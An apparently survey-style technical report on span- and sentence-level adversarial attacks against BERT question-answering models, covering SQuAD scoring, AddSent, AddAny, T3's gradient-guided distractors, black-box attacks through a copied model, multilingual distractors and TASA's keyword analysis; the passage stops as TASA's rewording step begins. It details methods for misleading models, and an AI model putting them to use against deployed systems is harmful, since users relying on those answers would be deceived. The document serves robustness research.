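# Span-level adversarial attacks on BERT-based question answering

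## How BERT finds an answer in a passage, and what counts as an attack

Extractive question answering means answering a question by copying a continuous stretch of text from a given passage. A program that does this selects where in the passage the answer starts and ends. Since late 2018, researchers have built many such programs on BERT, a neural network for processing text that a team at Google published that year.

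An adversarial attack on such a program is a deliberate change to the passage or the question that causes a mistake. A span-level attack changes one word, or a few adjacent words, and leaves the rest unchanged. Usually, a person reading the edited text would still give the original answer, but the program does not. Most of the published work dates from 2017 to 2022. The attacks are mainly useful as a diagnostic. If a harmless synonym is enough to make the program lose the answer, it was probably relying more on the original word than on the meaning of the sentence.

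### The task and its standard dataset

Most of the experiments use SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight each answer in the text, which produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla as an illustration. According to one sentence in it, two of his uncles raised enough money in January 1880 to help him leave Gospić for Prague, where he was to study. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the gold answer, the one annotators marked as correct, is "Prague". That sentence names two cities and contains neither "city" nor "move", so a reader has to know that leaving one place for another means moving to the second.

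Not every question requires that much. The dataset's designers told crowdworkers to use their own words and disabled copy-and-paste on the paragraph, but when they labelled 192 development questions by hand, only 33.3% involved a synonym and 9.1% involved world knowledge. Even if those groups never overlap, more than half of the sample required neither to connect the question's main words with the answer sentence (the sentence that contains the gold answer). A program that only looks for shared words could therefore often find that sentence.

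In SQuAD 1.1, the version most of the attacks use, every question has an answer in its passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) points out that a model can therefore pick whichever span looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. Their SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer and lets a model decline to answer. Each new question was written so that the passage contains something of the right type, such as a wrong treaty for a question about a treaty. Version 1.1 has 10,570 development questions, while version 2.0 has 11,873, of which 5,945 have no answer. The team inspected 100 of the new questions and found that 93 were unanswerable, so some of the labels are wrong.

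### From scores to an answer

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) takes the question and the passage as one sequence, with a special classification token at the front and a separator token between the two texts. A token is a word or a piece of a rarer word. BERT applies self-attention to the whole sequence, whereas many earlier models encoded the two texts separately and compared them afterwards. In each layer, self-attention recomputes every token's vector from a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors. Information from "city" in the question can therefore flow into the vector for "Prague" in the passage, and vice versa, in each of the 12 layers of BERT-base or the 24 layers of BERT-large.

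After the last layer each token i has a final vector Tᵢ. Training on SQuAD adds just two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. The dot product S·Tᵢ is the token's start score and E·Tᵢ its end score. A candidate answer that runs from token i to token j gets

score(i, j) = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, where j ≥ i,

and the model returns the candidate with the highest score. The condition j ≥ i rules out answers that end before they begin.

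Take a five-word passage, "Tesla left Gospić for Prague", and the question "What city did Tesla move to?" All the scores here are invented.

| | Tesla | left | Gospić | for | Prague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start score | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| End score | 0.0 | −1.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 3.8 |

"Prague" has the highest start score and "Gospić" the highest end score. These scores add up to 8.5, but the pair is invalid because the answer would start at the fifth word and end at the third. Among the valid pairs, "Prague" alone scores 4.0 + 3.8 = 7.8, "Gospić" alone 2.5 + 4.5 = 7.0, and "Gospić for Prague" 2.5 + 3.8 = 6.3. The model answers "Prague", by a margin of 0.8.

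BERT turns scores into probabilities with a softmax. It raises e to each start score and divides each result by the sum of the results over the passage, then does the same with the end scores. "Prague" has a start probability of about 0.78 and an end probability of about 0.33. Their product, about 0.26, is a probability for the whole span, and training increases the logarithm of this product for the correct answer. Ranking spans by this product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of scores, because the two denominators are the same for every span.

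An attacker therefore only has to raise a wrong answer's score above the right one's. Lowering the score of "Prague" by 0.9, or raising that of "Gospić" by 0.9, is enough to change the output, and no later step checks the chosen answer against the passage. In BERT-base, the two vectors added for question answering contain 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, compared with about 110 million in the whole network, so any matching of question to passage happens almost entirely in the layers below.

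For SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues use the classification token to represent "no answer". The no-answer score is S·C + E·C, where C is that token's final vector. The model gives an answer only if the best span's score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold τ, which they tune on the development set. Suppose, again with invented values, that the no-answer score is 7.0 and τ is 0.5, so a span must score above 7.5. "Prague" qualifies at 7.8. An edit that lowers its score by 0.4 makes the model return no answer, even though the score for "Gospić" has not risen.

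### Exact match and F1

Two measures run through the whole literature. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the predicted answer is identical to a gold answer, once the scorer has dropped punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the prediction, and

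F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a question has several gold answers, the scorer keeps the best F1 among them, and then averages over all questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues cite a case where two people gave different answers, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer one is the gold answer and the shorter one is the prediction, then without "the", the gold answer has four words and the prediction has two, both of them in the gold answer. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. EM is 0. Most of the mismatch between human annotators came from disagreements like this, over an inessential phrase. On the original test set, they reached 77.0% EM against one another but 86.8% F1.

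Average EM can never exceed average F1. A prediction that equals one of the gold answers scores 1 on both measures, and one that equals none of them scores 0 on EM and at least 0 on F1. EM is therefore no higher than F1 on each question, and averaging over the same questions preserves this. The same holds for unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, where both scores are 1 if the model declines to answer and 0 otherwise. If a results table shows EM above F1, it contains a mistake or the two figures come from different questions.

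BERT-base scored 80.8 EM and 88.5 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 development set in 2018. The 7.7-point gap is all partial credit, since the model averaged an F1 of about 0.40 on the 19.2% of questions it did not get exactly right. An edit that changes the model's answer from the correct "Prague" to "Gospić for Prague" lowers EM on that question from 1 to 0 and F1 from 1 to 0.5, while an edit that changes it to "Gospić" lowers both to 0. A large fall in EM alone may therefore partly reflect answers that contain extra words or leave some out.

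### What makes an edit an attack

Deleting "Prague" from the passage would make BERT fail, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw in the model. Jia and Liang therefore require that a person given the edited passage would still judge the answer correct, and that the edited example stay "close" to the original, though they leave the meaning of "close" fairly open. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a word-swapping attack on text classifiers, and sets stricter requirements. People must judge the edited text the same way as the original, its meaning must stay similar, and it must read naturally.

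For question answering, the most important condition is that people still judge the gold answer correct. Changing Tesla's two uncles to three alters the meaning of the paragraph, but "Prague" is still the correct answer. Changing "leave Gospić for Prague" to "leave Prague for Gospić" makes the gold answer wrong, even though every word is kept. An automatic similarity score might well rate the second edit as closer to the original than the first. The figure to look for in any study is answer preservation, the share of attacked examples for which people still find the gold answer correct.

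Jia and Liang were wary of editing existing sentences for this reason. They argued that most changes to a sentence change its meaning, and reliable automatic paraphrasing was hard to come by in 2017, so their attack, AddSent, adds a new sentence and leaves the others unchanged. Span-level attacks edit the existing text, so they risk changing its meaning.

So far the mistake has been oversensitivity, where the model's answer changes although the correct answer stays the same. Welbl et al. (2020) study the reverse, undersensitivity, where a change to the question alters its meaning but the model repeats its old answer. For example, if the question about the Tesla paragraph becomes "What city did Edison move to in 1880?", "Prague" is no longer correct. An undersensitivity attack is valid only if the original gold answer no longer holds. The attack also requires a model that can return no answer.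 A model trained only on SQuAD 1.1 must return a span for every question, so repeating "Prague" would be weak evidence of undersensitivity.

In *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, Nizar and Kobren (2020) also distinguish targeted attacks, which try to elicit one particular wrong answer, from non-targeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim model, the model under attack. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute directly how a small change at each input token would move the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and collect outputs. Jin and colleagues let the attacker see the model's confidence scores, while Nizar and Kobren assume the attacker sees only the answers. Withholding the scores gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a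 copy of the victim on its answers. Nizar and Kobren did this using random Wikipedia paragraphs and "questions" made of words sampled from each paragraph. Their copy reached 83.6 F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions, compared with 89.9 for the victim.

Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" attacks differently. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as white-box if it uses the model's predictions at all. This report uses "black-box" for any attack that relies only on the model's outputs, including probabilities.

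There is also no settled vocabulary for the size of an edit. Tran and colleagues list perturbations at the level of characters (a misspelling), words (a swapped word) and sentences (an added or rewritten sentence). They include no span level, although attacks on phrases existed well before their list. The line between word and phrase is also hard to draw. *TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces "investigated" with "looked into", which turns one word into two. "Span-level" is a loose label, and here it covers any in-place edit of one word or a few adjacent words in the passage or the question. It does not mean an attack on the answer span, the other common use of "span" in this field. Attacks that must preserve the gold answer normally leave those words unchanged.

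### Choosing which words to change

A passage of a hundred words, each with several possible replacements, allows far too many combinations to try them all. Black-box attacks usually begin by ranking the words, and the ranking relies on an importance score: the fall in the model's probability for its answer when a word, or a longer span, disappears. Cao and colleagues make the word disappear by putting a mask token in its place. For a word x, a passage c, a question q and the gold answer a,

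importance(x) = p(a | c, q) − p(a | c with x masked, q).

Suppose the answer sentence is "Tesla moved to Prague in 1880", the question is again about the city he moved to in 1880, and the model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.90. The figures below are invented too.

| Masked word | Probability of "Prague" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| moved | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 1880 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Tesla | 0.82 | 0.08 |

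The attacker first tries replacing "moved" with "relocated" or "went". If the model's answer doesn't change, the next candidate is "1880", but a date has no ready synonym, and a different date might make the gold answer wrong. A high score therefore helps the attacker only if the word has a replacement that keeps the gold answer correct.

Jin and colleagues delete the word instead. If the model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.62 in "Tesla to Prague in 1880", the importance of "moved" by deletion is 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28. Deletion moves "Prague" from fourth place to third, so the attacker has to look up its probability at the new position, a step their classifiers don't require. Masking can also shift positions if a single mask token replaces a word that BERT had split into pieces, but not if the word was one token. When a deletion flips the predicted label, their formula adds the new label's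 gain in probability to the old label's drop. If the probability that a film review is positive falls from 0.90 to 0.30, and the probability that it is negative rises from 0.10 to 0.70, the deleted word scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20.

In a third version, *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) masks the word but measures the fall in the correct label's raw score, before the softmax. This matters when the model already gives the correct label a probability close to 1. With two labels, a lead of 10 in raw score means a probability of 0.99995 and a lead of 5 means 0.993, so masking a word can halve the lead while lowering the probability by less than 0.01. BERT-ATTACK, like TextFooler, targets classification and inference tasks. Attacks on question answering adopted the ranking step from this line of work.

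Ranking takes one model query per word, plus one for the unedited text, and testing replacements takes additional queries. On film reviews of about 215 words, TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries against BERT, and BERT-ATTACK needed 454. Cao and colleagues shorten the ranking by scoring only keywords, the content words that the answer sentence shares with the question, because they had found that BERT relies heavily on them.

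An importance score guides the attacker but should not be treated as a finding about the model. Because the scoring removes one word at a time, it can miss two words that each make up for the loss of the other. The mask token also appears in BERT's general training but, as Devlin and colleagues point out, never in its training for a specific task, so part of any drop in confidence may come from the unfamiliar token. Nor does a high score alone show that the model is using a shortcut, since a person who could not see the word "moved" would also be less sure of "Prague". Replacing "moved" with "relocated" is a better test because a human reader loses no information.

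## How AddSent and T3 mislead BERT by adding a sentence

AddSent, the best-known sentence-level attack, came out in 2017, a year before BERT, and several later attacks on BERT use it as their baseline. It adds a distractor to the passage, which is a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but does not answer it.

### Building a distractor with AddSent

Jia and Liang demonstrate AddSent on the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" AddSent first changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and names and numbers with near neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses are close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".

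AddSent next picks a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. For a proper noun that their software did not recognise as a person, place or other known kind of name, the fake answer is "Central Park". About 50 hand-written rules then combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

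The rules sometimes produce broken English, so five crowdworkers separately correct the sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the gold answer. AddSent appends each remaining version to the passage, queries the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. It leaves the passage unchanged if no version remains or if the first step found no word to change.

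A person who reads that an NBC division handles foreign distribution learns nothing about who handles ABC's domestic distribution. A model misses this difference if it answers "Central Park". Jia and Liang call this failure overstability. The mistake looks like oversensitivity if judged by the output alone, but the cause they propose is closer to undersensitivity, because the model treats a sentence with a changed meaning as if it still matched the question.

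AddSent adds its sentence at the end of the paragraph, a choice Jia and Liang describe as somewhat arbitrary. Adding it at the start would displace the topic sentence readers expect there, and adding it in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

### Variants of AddSent and their results

AddOneSent skips the queries and adds one of the approved sentences at random, so the attacker needs no access to the model.

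AddAny adds ten words to the end of the passage without requiring them to be grammatical. It starts with random common words and goes through them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words plus every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the expected F1 the most. Expected F1 is the average F1 of the model's possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so AddAny needs access to those probabilities. The search often takes thousands of queries. AddCommon runs the same search with only common words.

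Jia and Liang tested all four attacks on 1,000 SQuAD questions, using four models that averaged 75.7 F1 on the unedited passages. The average fell to 46.1 with AddCommon, about 43 with AddOneSent, 31.3 with AddSent and 6.7 with AddAny. They then ran AddSent on twelve more models. Across all sixteen models, all of which predate BERT, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

People did better than the models, with crowdworkers scoring 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. The last figure overstates the harm to people, because AddSent keeps the worst result among up to five versions of each passage, so one careless answer is enough to count as a failure. A more telling difference is that when the four main models went from right to wrong, they picked a span in the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100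 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that contradicted the gold answer.

Shared words explain part of the effect. Among the questions that an ensemble of BiDAF models (a question answering network from 2016) still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% had a run of four words in common with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those that the attack made it get wrong. The attack also failed more often on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word, which in a short question may remove most of the overlap between question and distractor. But AddCommon lowered average F1 by 30 points without choosing words from the question, so a distractor can work without copying the question.

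BERT resists AddSent better than the 2017 models did, but its score still drops sharply. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) found in *T3* that AddSent lowered BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 52.6 and BiDAF's from 70.6 to 32.0. Nizar and Kobren found nearly the same drop for BERT, from 89.9 to 53.2, although they left out the human corrections. Those corrections keep the examples valid and readable, but apparently do little to make them more misleading.

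In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a network about the size of BERT-base, and its EM fell from 85.5 to 68.9. That drop is about half of BERT's 34-point loss in Wang and colleagues' test, but the comparison can't establish that ELECTRA is more robust. One of Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's breakdowns covers 3,560 examples, while Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, so the score probably averages over all the candidate sentences instead of taking the worst one for each question. That would make the attack look weaker than it is.

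### T3: searching for the distractor

AddSent depends on fixed rules and a short list of fake answers. T3 replaces most of this with a search guided by the victim model's scores, and it also lets the attacker choose the outcome. In an answer-targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model return a particular wrong answer, such as "Donald Trump". In a position-targeted attack, the aim is to make it return whatever words are at a chosen position in the added sentence, and the search can change those words.

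In an example from Wang and colleagues, the passage is about the television series *Doctor Who*. The question is "Who ended the series in 1989?", and the gold answer is Jonathan Powell, the BBC controller who suspended production. T3 first turns the question into a statement containing the target answer, "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." This seed would contradict the passage, so the search has to change it enough to remove the contradiction while still causing the model to choose the target answer.

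Words are hard to search over because an attack cannot change "series" into "program" in small steps. T3 therefore uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into vectors and reconstructs the text from them. Its autoencoder follows the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The encoder works from the leaves up to the root, and the decoder works back down, producing one word at each node. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 500,000 Yelp reviews.

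The attack adds a small change z* to the seed's vector z, decodes the result into a sentence, adds that sentence to the passage and reads off BERT's start and end scores. It then adjusts z* to minimise

‖z*‖ + c · f(z + z*), with f = max(ℓₛ − Zₛ, −κ) + max(ℓₑ − Zₑ, −κ).

Zₛ is the start score at the target position, and ℓₛ is the highest start score at any other position. Zₑ and ℓₑ are the corresponding end scores. The first term keeps the new sentence close to the seed, and the constant c sets the weight of the attack relative to that closeness. Once a target score leads by the margin κ, increasing its lead no longer improves the objective.

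In an invented example, the target is the single word "Chicago", with a start score of 3.1 and an end score of 5.0. The highest competing scores are 4.0 for the start and 4.5 for the end, and κ is 0.2. The start term is 4.0 − 3.1 = 0.9. The end term would be 4.5 − 5.0 = −0.5, but κ limits it to −0.2, so f is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Raising the end score further would not reduce f, so the search concentrates on the start score.

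The search uses the gradient to determine which way to adjust z*, and choosing a single word at each node would block that gradient. During the search, the decoder therefore outputs a weighted mixture of words at each node. It gradually shifts the weight toward one word and chooses single words only at the end. In the answer-targeted version, the target's words stay fixed throughout.

For the *Doctor Who* question, the added sentence is "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model's answer changes from "Jonathan Powell" to "Donald Trump".

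T3 comes in two forms. T3(SENT) changes the vector at the root, which affects the whole sentence, while T3(WORD) changes the vectors at the leaves, one for each word. T3(WORD) misleads models more often but produces worse English, such as the distractor "Teachers on their group group Donald Trump." When crowdworkers compared pairs of sentences for quality, T3(SENT) received 69.5% of the votes.

To avoid contradicting the passage, T3 is supposed to reject any distractor that shares a word with the answer sentence. This test is crude, since two sentences can contradict each other without sharing a word. The published examples also don't follow it strictly. For example, the distractor about teachers shares the word "teachers" with the sentence that answers the question.

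The position-targeted T3(WORD) attack lowered BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 33.2, and the answer-targeted version lowered it to 47.3, compared with 52.6 under AddSent. BERT returned exactly the attacker's chosen answer on 43.4% of questions under T3(WORD) and 32.1% under T3(SENT), compared with 1.4% under an earlier method that adds the same sequence of words to every passage.

The position-targeted attack cut BERT's F1 by 55.4 points and BiDAF's by 53.0. Because BERT started much higher, it lost a smaller share of its F1, 63% compared with BiDAF's 75%. Its larger point loss therefore doesn't show that BERT is more fragile than BiDAF, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that BERT is insecure.

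T3 is a white-box attack, but its distractor sentences also mislead models other than the one they were made for. Distractors made for one BERT model lowered the F1 of a second, which had the same architecture but different weights, to 36.4. Distractors made for BiDAF lowered BERT's F1 only to between 56 and 58, a smaller drop than AddSent causes.

In a test of 100 questions, human F1 fell from 91.0 to 81.8 with T3(SENT) and to 82.9 with T3(WORD). Most of people's wrong answers were not the fake answer. Some of the loss came from ties between crowdworkers, which Wang and colleagues had broken at random. Breaking ties in favour of the gold answer raised the T3(WORD) score from 82.9 to 89.2. The same rule might also raise the score on unedited passages, but they do not report that score.

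The position-targeted attack depends heavily on its starting sentence. With the same number of search steps, it lowered BERT's F1 to 33.2 when the starting sentence came from the question, 55.2 when it came from the answer sentence, and 74.4 when it was a random sentence. Much of the attack's effect evidently comes from resemblance to the question.

### Where the distractor goes

Wang and colleagues also tested finished distractors at the start, middle and end of the passage. The table gives the F1 of a BERT model not used in the search, so a lower F1 means a stronger attack.

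| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3(WORD) | 36.3 | 43.4 | 36.4 |
| T3(SENT) | 47.0 | 56.7 | 52.0 |

In both rows, the attack is weakest when the distractor is in the middle of the passage. Placing it at the start is clearly best only for T3(SENT), while for T3(WORD) the start works about as well as the end. T3 builds its question answering distractors for the end of the passage, which should favour that position, so the result for the start is a little more impressive than it looks.

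They infer from these scores that BERT attends more to both ends of a passage and tends to overlook the middle. They did not measure attention in this test, and other evidence makes the inference doubtful. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers are in the first sentence, so a model could easily learn to favour that position. In the same study, BERT trained only on those questions scored 85.8 F1 on answers in the first sentence and 12.1 on answers elsewhere.

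But BERT trained on the full dataset scored 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the rest. A model that overlooked the middle of its passages should score lower on the rest. However, the test doesn't separate middle sentences from final ones, and a mild preference for the start might matter only when a passage contains two candidate answers, as it does under attack. Nizar and Kobren tried their own distractors at both ends of the passage and saw no large difference in overall F1, although some individual attacks worked in only one position.

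Later results for large language models also differ on which position is most vulnerable. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues gave a model several passages without the answer and measured how likely it was to answer anyway. The probability was 36–44% when the most distracting passage came first or last and 28–34% when it came in between. With passages from a real search system, reordering made almost no difference, because helpful and distracting passages both tended to rank near the top. In *EXCISE* (2026), a study of medical question answering, all nine models were least accurate with the distractor at the end, by 4.1 to 10.5 points.

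A distractor's content can matter more than its position. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models multiple-choice questions with two statements, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. When the misleading statement was true but concerned another entity, time or place, much like an AddSent distractor, the models chose the wrong answer in 0.9% of cases. When it was false, they did so in 21.0% of cases, and in 38.1% when it came first. This suggests that newer models have largely overcome AddSent-style distractors, but the test is easier than SQuAD in that it counts only questions each model could already answer without a passage.

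### Attacking through a copied model

AddAny reduced BERT's F1 from 89.9 to 5.9 in Nizar and Kobren's test when they ran it directly on the model with access to its probabilities. To attack a victim model that returns only answers, they ran AddAny on a copy they had trained to imitate it, then gave the resulting word sequences to the victim.

Plain AddAny transferred badly, reducing the copy to 9.7 F1 but the victim only to 68.3. It stops as soon as the copy's top answer is completely wrong, so it may have found only a quirk of the copy. Nizar and Kobren changed the stopping rule so that the search continues until none of the copy's k most probable answers shares a word with the gold answer. This reduced the victim to 42.4 F1, about 11 points lower than AddSent did. With a copy trained on passages of random words, the attack still reduced the victim to 52.2.

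AddSent and the improved AddAny often fail on different questions. Running both attacks and keeping the victim model's lower score on each question reduces its F1 to 31.9.

One test question asks which theatre was the best example of "Polish monumental theatre". The search added the words "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main", and BERT answered "land main" instead of the Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre. Several of the question's words, mixed with a few others, were enough to change BERT's answer, even though the added text makes no claim that could contradict the gold answer and "land main" is not the name of anything.

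### Distractors in another language

An example like that suggests BERT simply matches the question's words to words in the passage. Attacks on multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages, are a good test of this because a translated distractor shares few words with the question.

Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, trained multilingual BERT on English SQuAD and tested it on MLQA, a dataset with parallel questions and passages in seven languages, so a German question can be paired with a Spanish passage. Their attack most similar to AddSent creates a distracting sentence by turning the question into a statement, replacing one of its entities and adding a random answer. They translated this sentence and inserted it at a random place in the passage, without human corrections.

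When all the text was in English, the attack lowered the F1 of ordinary BERT on SQuAD from 86.0 to 47.8, and that of multilingual BERT from 89.0 to 38.3. Another distractor kept the question's entities but contained no answer. It lowered multilingual BERT's F1 to 67.8 but did not mislead ordinary BERT, which scored 87.2. Repeating the question's words is therefore not always enough to mislead a model.

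Another version keeps the question's entities and supplies a wrong answer. It does the most damage, but it directly contradicts the passage, and the check on human readers does not fully resolve this problem. Two annotators identified the added sentence, or noticed that there was none, in 99% of 100 English examples, but this does not confirm that the gold answer is still correct.

The next table shows multilingual BERT's F1 with the AddSent-like distractor, averaged over all pairs of question and passage languages. Without an attack, the average is 52.1.

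| Language of the distractor | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same as the question | 15.7 |
| English | 27.7 |
| German | 33.1 |
| Same as the passage | 36.3 |
| Chinese | 37.8 |

Distractors in all three languages must have worked on questions in other languages, because the cases where the distractor and question share a language can't account for the whole fall in these averages. Only seven of the 49 language pairs have a question in English. Even if an English distractor lowered all seven scores from 100 to 0, the average would fall by 100/7, or 14.3 points. It actually fell by 24.4. German distractors lowered the average by 19.0, which also exceeds this limit. Chinese distractors lowered it by 14.3, which equals the limit, but the model's scores on Chinese questions were certainly not 100 to begin with.

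In one published case, the question is in German, the passage is in Spanish and the distractor is in English. The question asks for an example of a programming language for writing macros. The distractor reads "RCA Records is an example of a TBD used to write macros", and the model answers "RCA Records". No word of the distractor appears in the question, where "macros" is "Makros".

So multilingual BERT, at least, does more than match identical words. It probably compares vectors, which can be similar for words that look different. T3's *Doctor Who* example suggests the same within English, since "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" shares no word with "Who ended the series in 1989?" But Wang and colleagues selected this example, and they do not say whether BERT or BiDAF gave the answer.

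Sharing exact words with the question may still make a distractor more effective. The attack is much stronger when the distractor is in the question's language, but such a distractor also shares many of the question's words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of language from that of shared words. Names and numbers also often stay the same in translation, particularly between languages that use the Latin alphabet.

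The Chinese result also calls for caution because some of the loss may come from the presence of a foreign sentence, whatever it says. A Chinese distractor with an altered question and no answer still lowered the average to 41.5, a drop about three quarters as large as the one caused by the version with a fake answer. Rosenthal and colleagues did not test an unrelated foreign sentence.

A span-level attack therefore won't automatically break the match between question and answer sentence by replacing a keyword with a synonym. If BERT recognises "program" as close to "series", it will often recognise other synonyms too, so the attacker has to find replacements that a person accepts but BERT fails to recognise.

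## How TASA rewords the answer sentence and adds a false copy

Cao and colleagues look for such replacements among the keywords of the answer sentence. Their attack, TASA (Twin Answer Sentences Attack), makes two sentences out of that one. The first keeps the gold answer but replaces the keywords with synonyms. The second, added at the end of the passage, keeps the keywords but names different people or things and gives a wrong answer. This plan makes sense only if BERT depends heavily on keywords, so they tested that first.

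### Deleting words from the answer sentence

Cao and colleagues tested BERT-base, trained as usual on SQuAD 1.1, on edited versions of the development passages. They sorted the words that an answer sentence shares with its question into named entities, other content words, and function words such as "the" and "in". For each group, they made one version of the sentence without those words and one that kept only those words. They kept the gold answer and the rest of the passage in every version.

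The example question is "In what city is the Moscone Center located?" BERT scored 80.91 EM and 88.23 F1 on unedited passages, and the table shows how much each deletion changed those scores.

| Version | Answer sentence | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | The annual NFL Experience was held at the Moscone Center located in San Francisco. | | |
| Without shared entities | The annual NFL Experience was held at the located in San Francisco. | −5.39 | −4.17 |
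| Without shared content words | The annual NFL Experience held at the Moscone Center in San Francisco. | −18.62 | −16.71 |
| Without shared function words | The annual NFL Experience was held at Moscone Center located San Francisco. | −5.20 | −3.18 |
| Only shared entities | Moscone Center San Francisco. | −23.42 | −15.90 |
| Only shared content words | Was located San Francisco. | −5.27 | −1.81 |
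| Only shared function words | The in San Francisco. | −24.08 | −22.34 |

("Was" counts as a shared content word because it is a form of the same verb as "is".)

Deleting the shared content words lowered EM more than three times as much as deleting either of the other groups. Keeping only those words lowered EM slightly, and the small fall in F1 suggests that many of the new mistakes were answers with a word too many or too few. BiDAF depended on the shared content words even more. Its EM fell 24.43 points without them and rose 0.86 points when only they were kept.

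Cao and colleagues also shuffled the words in the version with only shared content words. BERT then scored 4.07 EM points higher than on the unedited passages. But that figure is the best result among several random orders, while BERT gets only one try at the unedited passage. If BERT finds the answer to a question in 60% of the possible orders, a single random order succeeds 60% of the time, but at least one of five succeeds 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99).

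How much this raises the score depends on how the best result was chosen, which the paper does not specify. Choosing the best order separately for each question could inflate the score a lot, but choosing the best of several complete runs would add little, because luck mostly averages out over 10,570 questions. The gain is therefore poor evidence that shuffling helps, though it suggests that BERT can often answer correctly without the original word order.

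In another condition, BERT received only the intact answer sentence, and EM rose by 2.79 points. The gain suggests that the other sentences sometimes supply a wrong answer, much as a distractor does. Cao and colleagues instead infer that BERT almost ignores the other sentences, but in that case deleting them should have made no difference. Cutting the passage down also does part of the task for the model, because choosing which sentence to keep requires knowing the gold answer.

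### Objections to the deletion test

The deletion test is open to the same objection as masking, since "Was located San Francisco" is unlike almost anything in BERT's training.

This objection is strongest for the large drops, where BERT may have failed because the text was strange rather than because a keyword was missing. But deleting the function words also breaks the grammar, and it lowered EM by only 5.20 points. Strangeness alone probably doesn't explain a drop of 18.62 points, unless losing a verb or noun disrupts BERT much more than losing "the".

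This objection is weaker against the small drop. Unfamiliar text should make the task harder, if it has any effect, yet BERT still did well with only the shared content words. Evidently, those words are often enough for BERT to find the answer. But the test can't show that BERT relies on them as much when it also has names and grammar.

Shortening a sentence also makes the question easier, because it leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. The unedited Moscone Center sentence has 14 words and therefore 105 possible spans, while "Was located San Francisco" has four words and 10. The sentences cut down to entities or function words also have fewer spans, yet BERT lost more than 23 EM points on both kinds. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence than the small 5.27-point loss alone.

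The groups also differ in size. If a question shares no named entity with the answer sentence, deleting the shared entities leaves that sentence unchanged. The average loss of 5.39 points therefore understates the loss when there is an entity to delete.

No one measured how people cope with the same deletions either. A person would probably answer "San Francisco" from "Was located San Francisco" too. But some deletions leave a question that nobody could answer. For example, the question "Who designed the bridge next to the tower?" shares the content words "designed", "bridge" and "tower" with the invented sentence "Smith designed the tower and Jones designed the bridge". Deleting those words from the sentence leaves "Smith the and Jones the". Part of BERT's 18.62-point loss may come from cases like this.

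The lowest score in the table is the hardest to explain by keyword matching alone. BERT still found the exact answer to more than half of the questions (56.83 EM, from 80.91 − 24.08) when the answer sentence contained only the answer and function words. It may have used the type of answer the question called for, such as a city, and the topic of the surrounding sentences, which were still there. Cao and colleagues' conclusion in the abstract that the models "mainly rely on keyword matching" fits these results better than their stronger claim in the body of the paper that both models can answer solely from the shared content words.

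### Rewording the keywords

TASA is a black-box attack that replaces keywords instead of deleting them and needs the victim model's probabilities.

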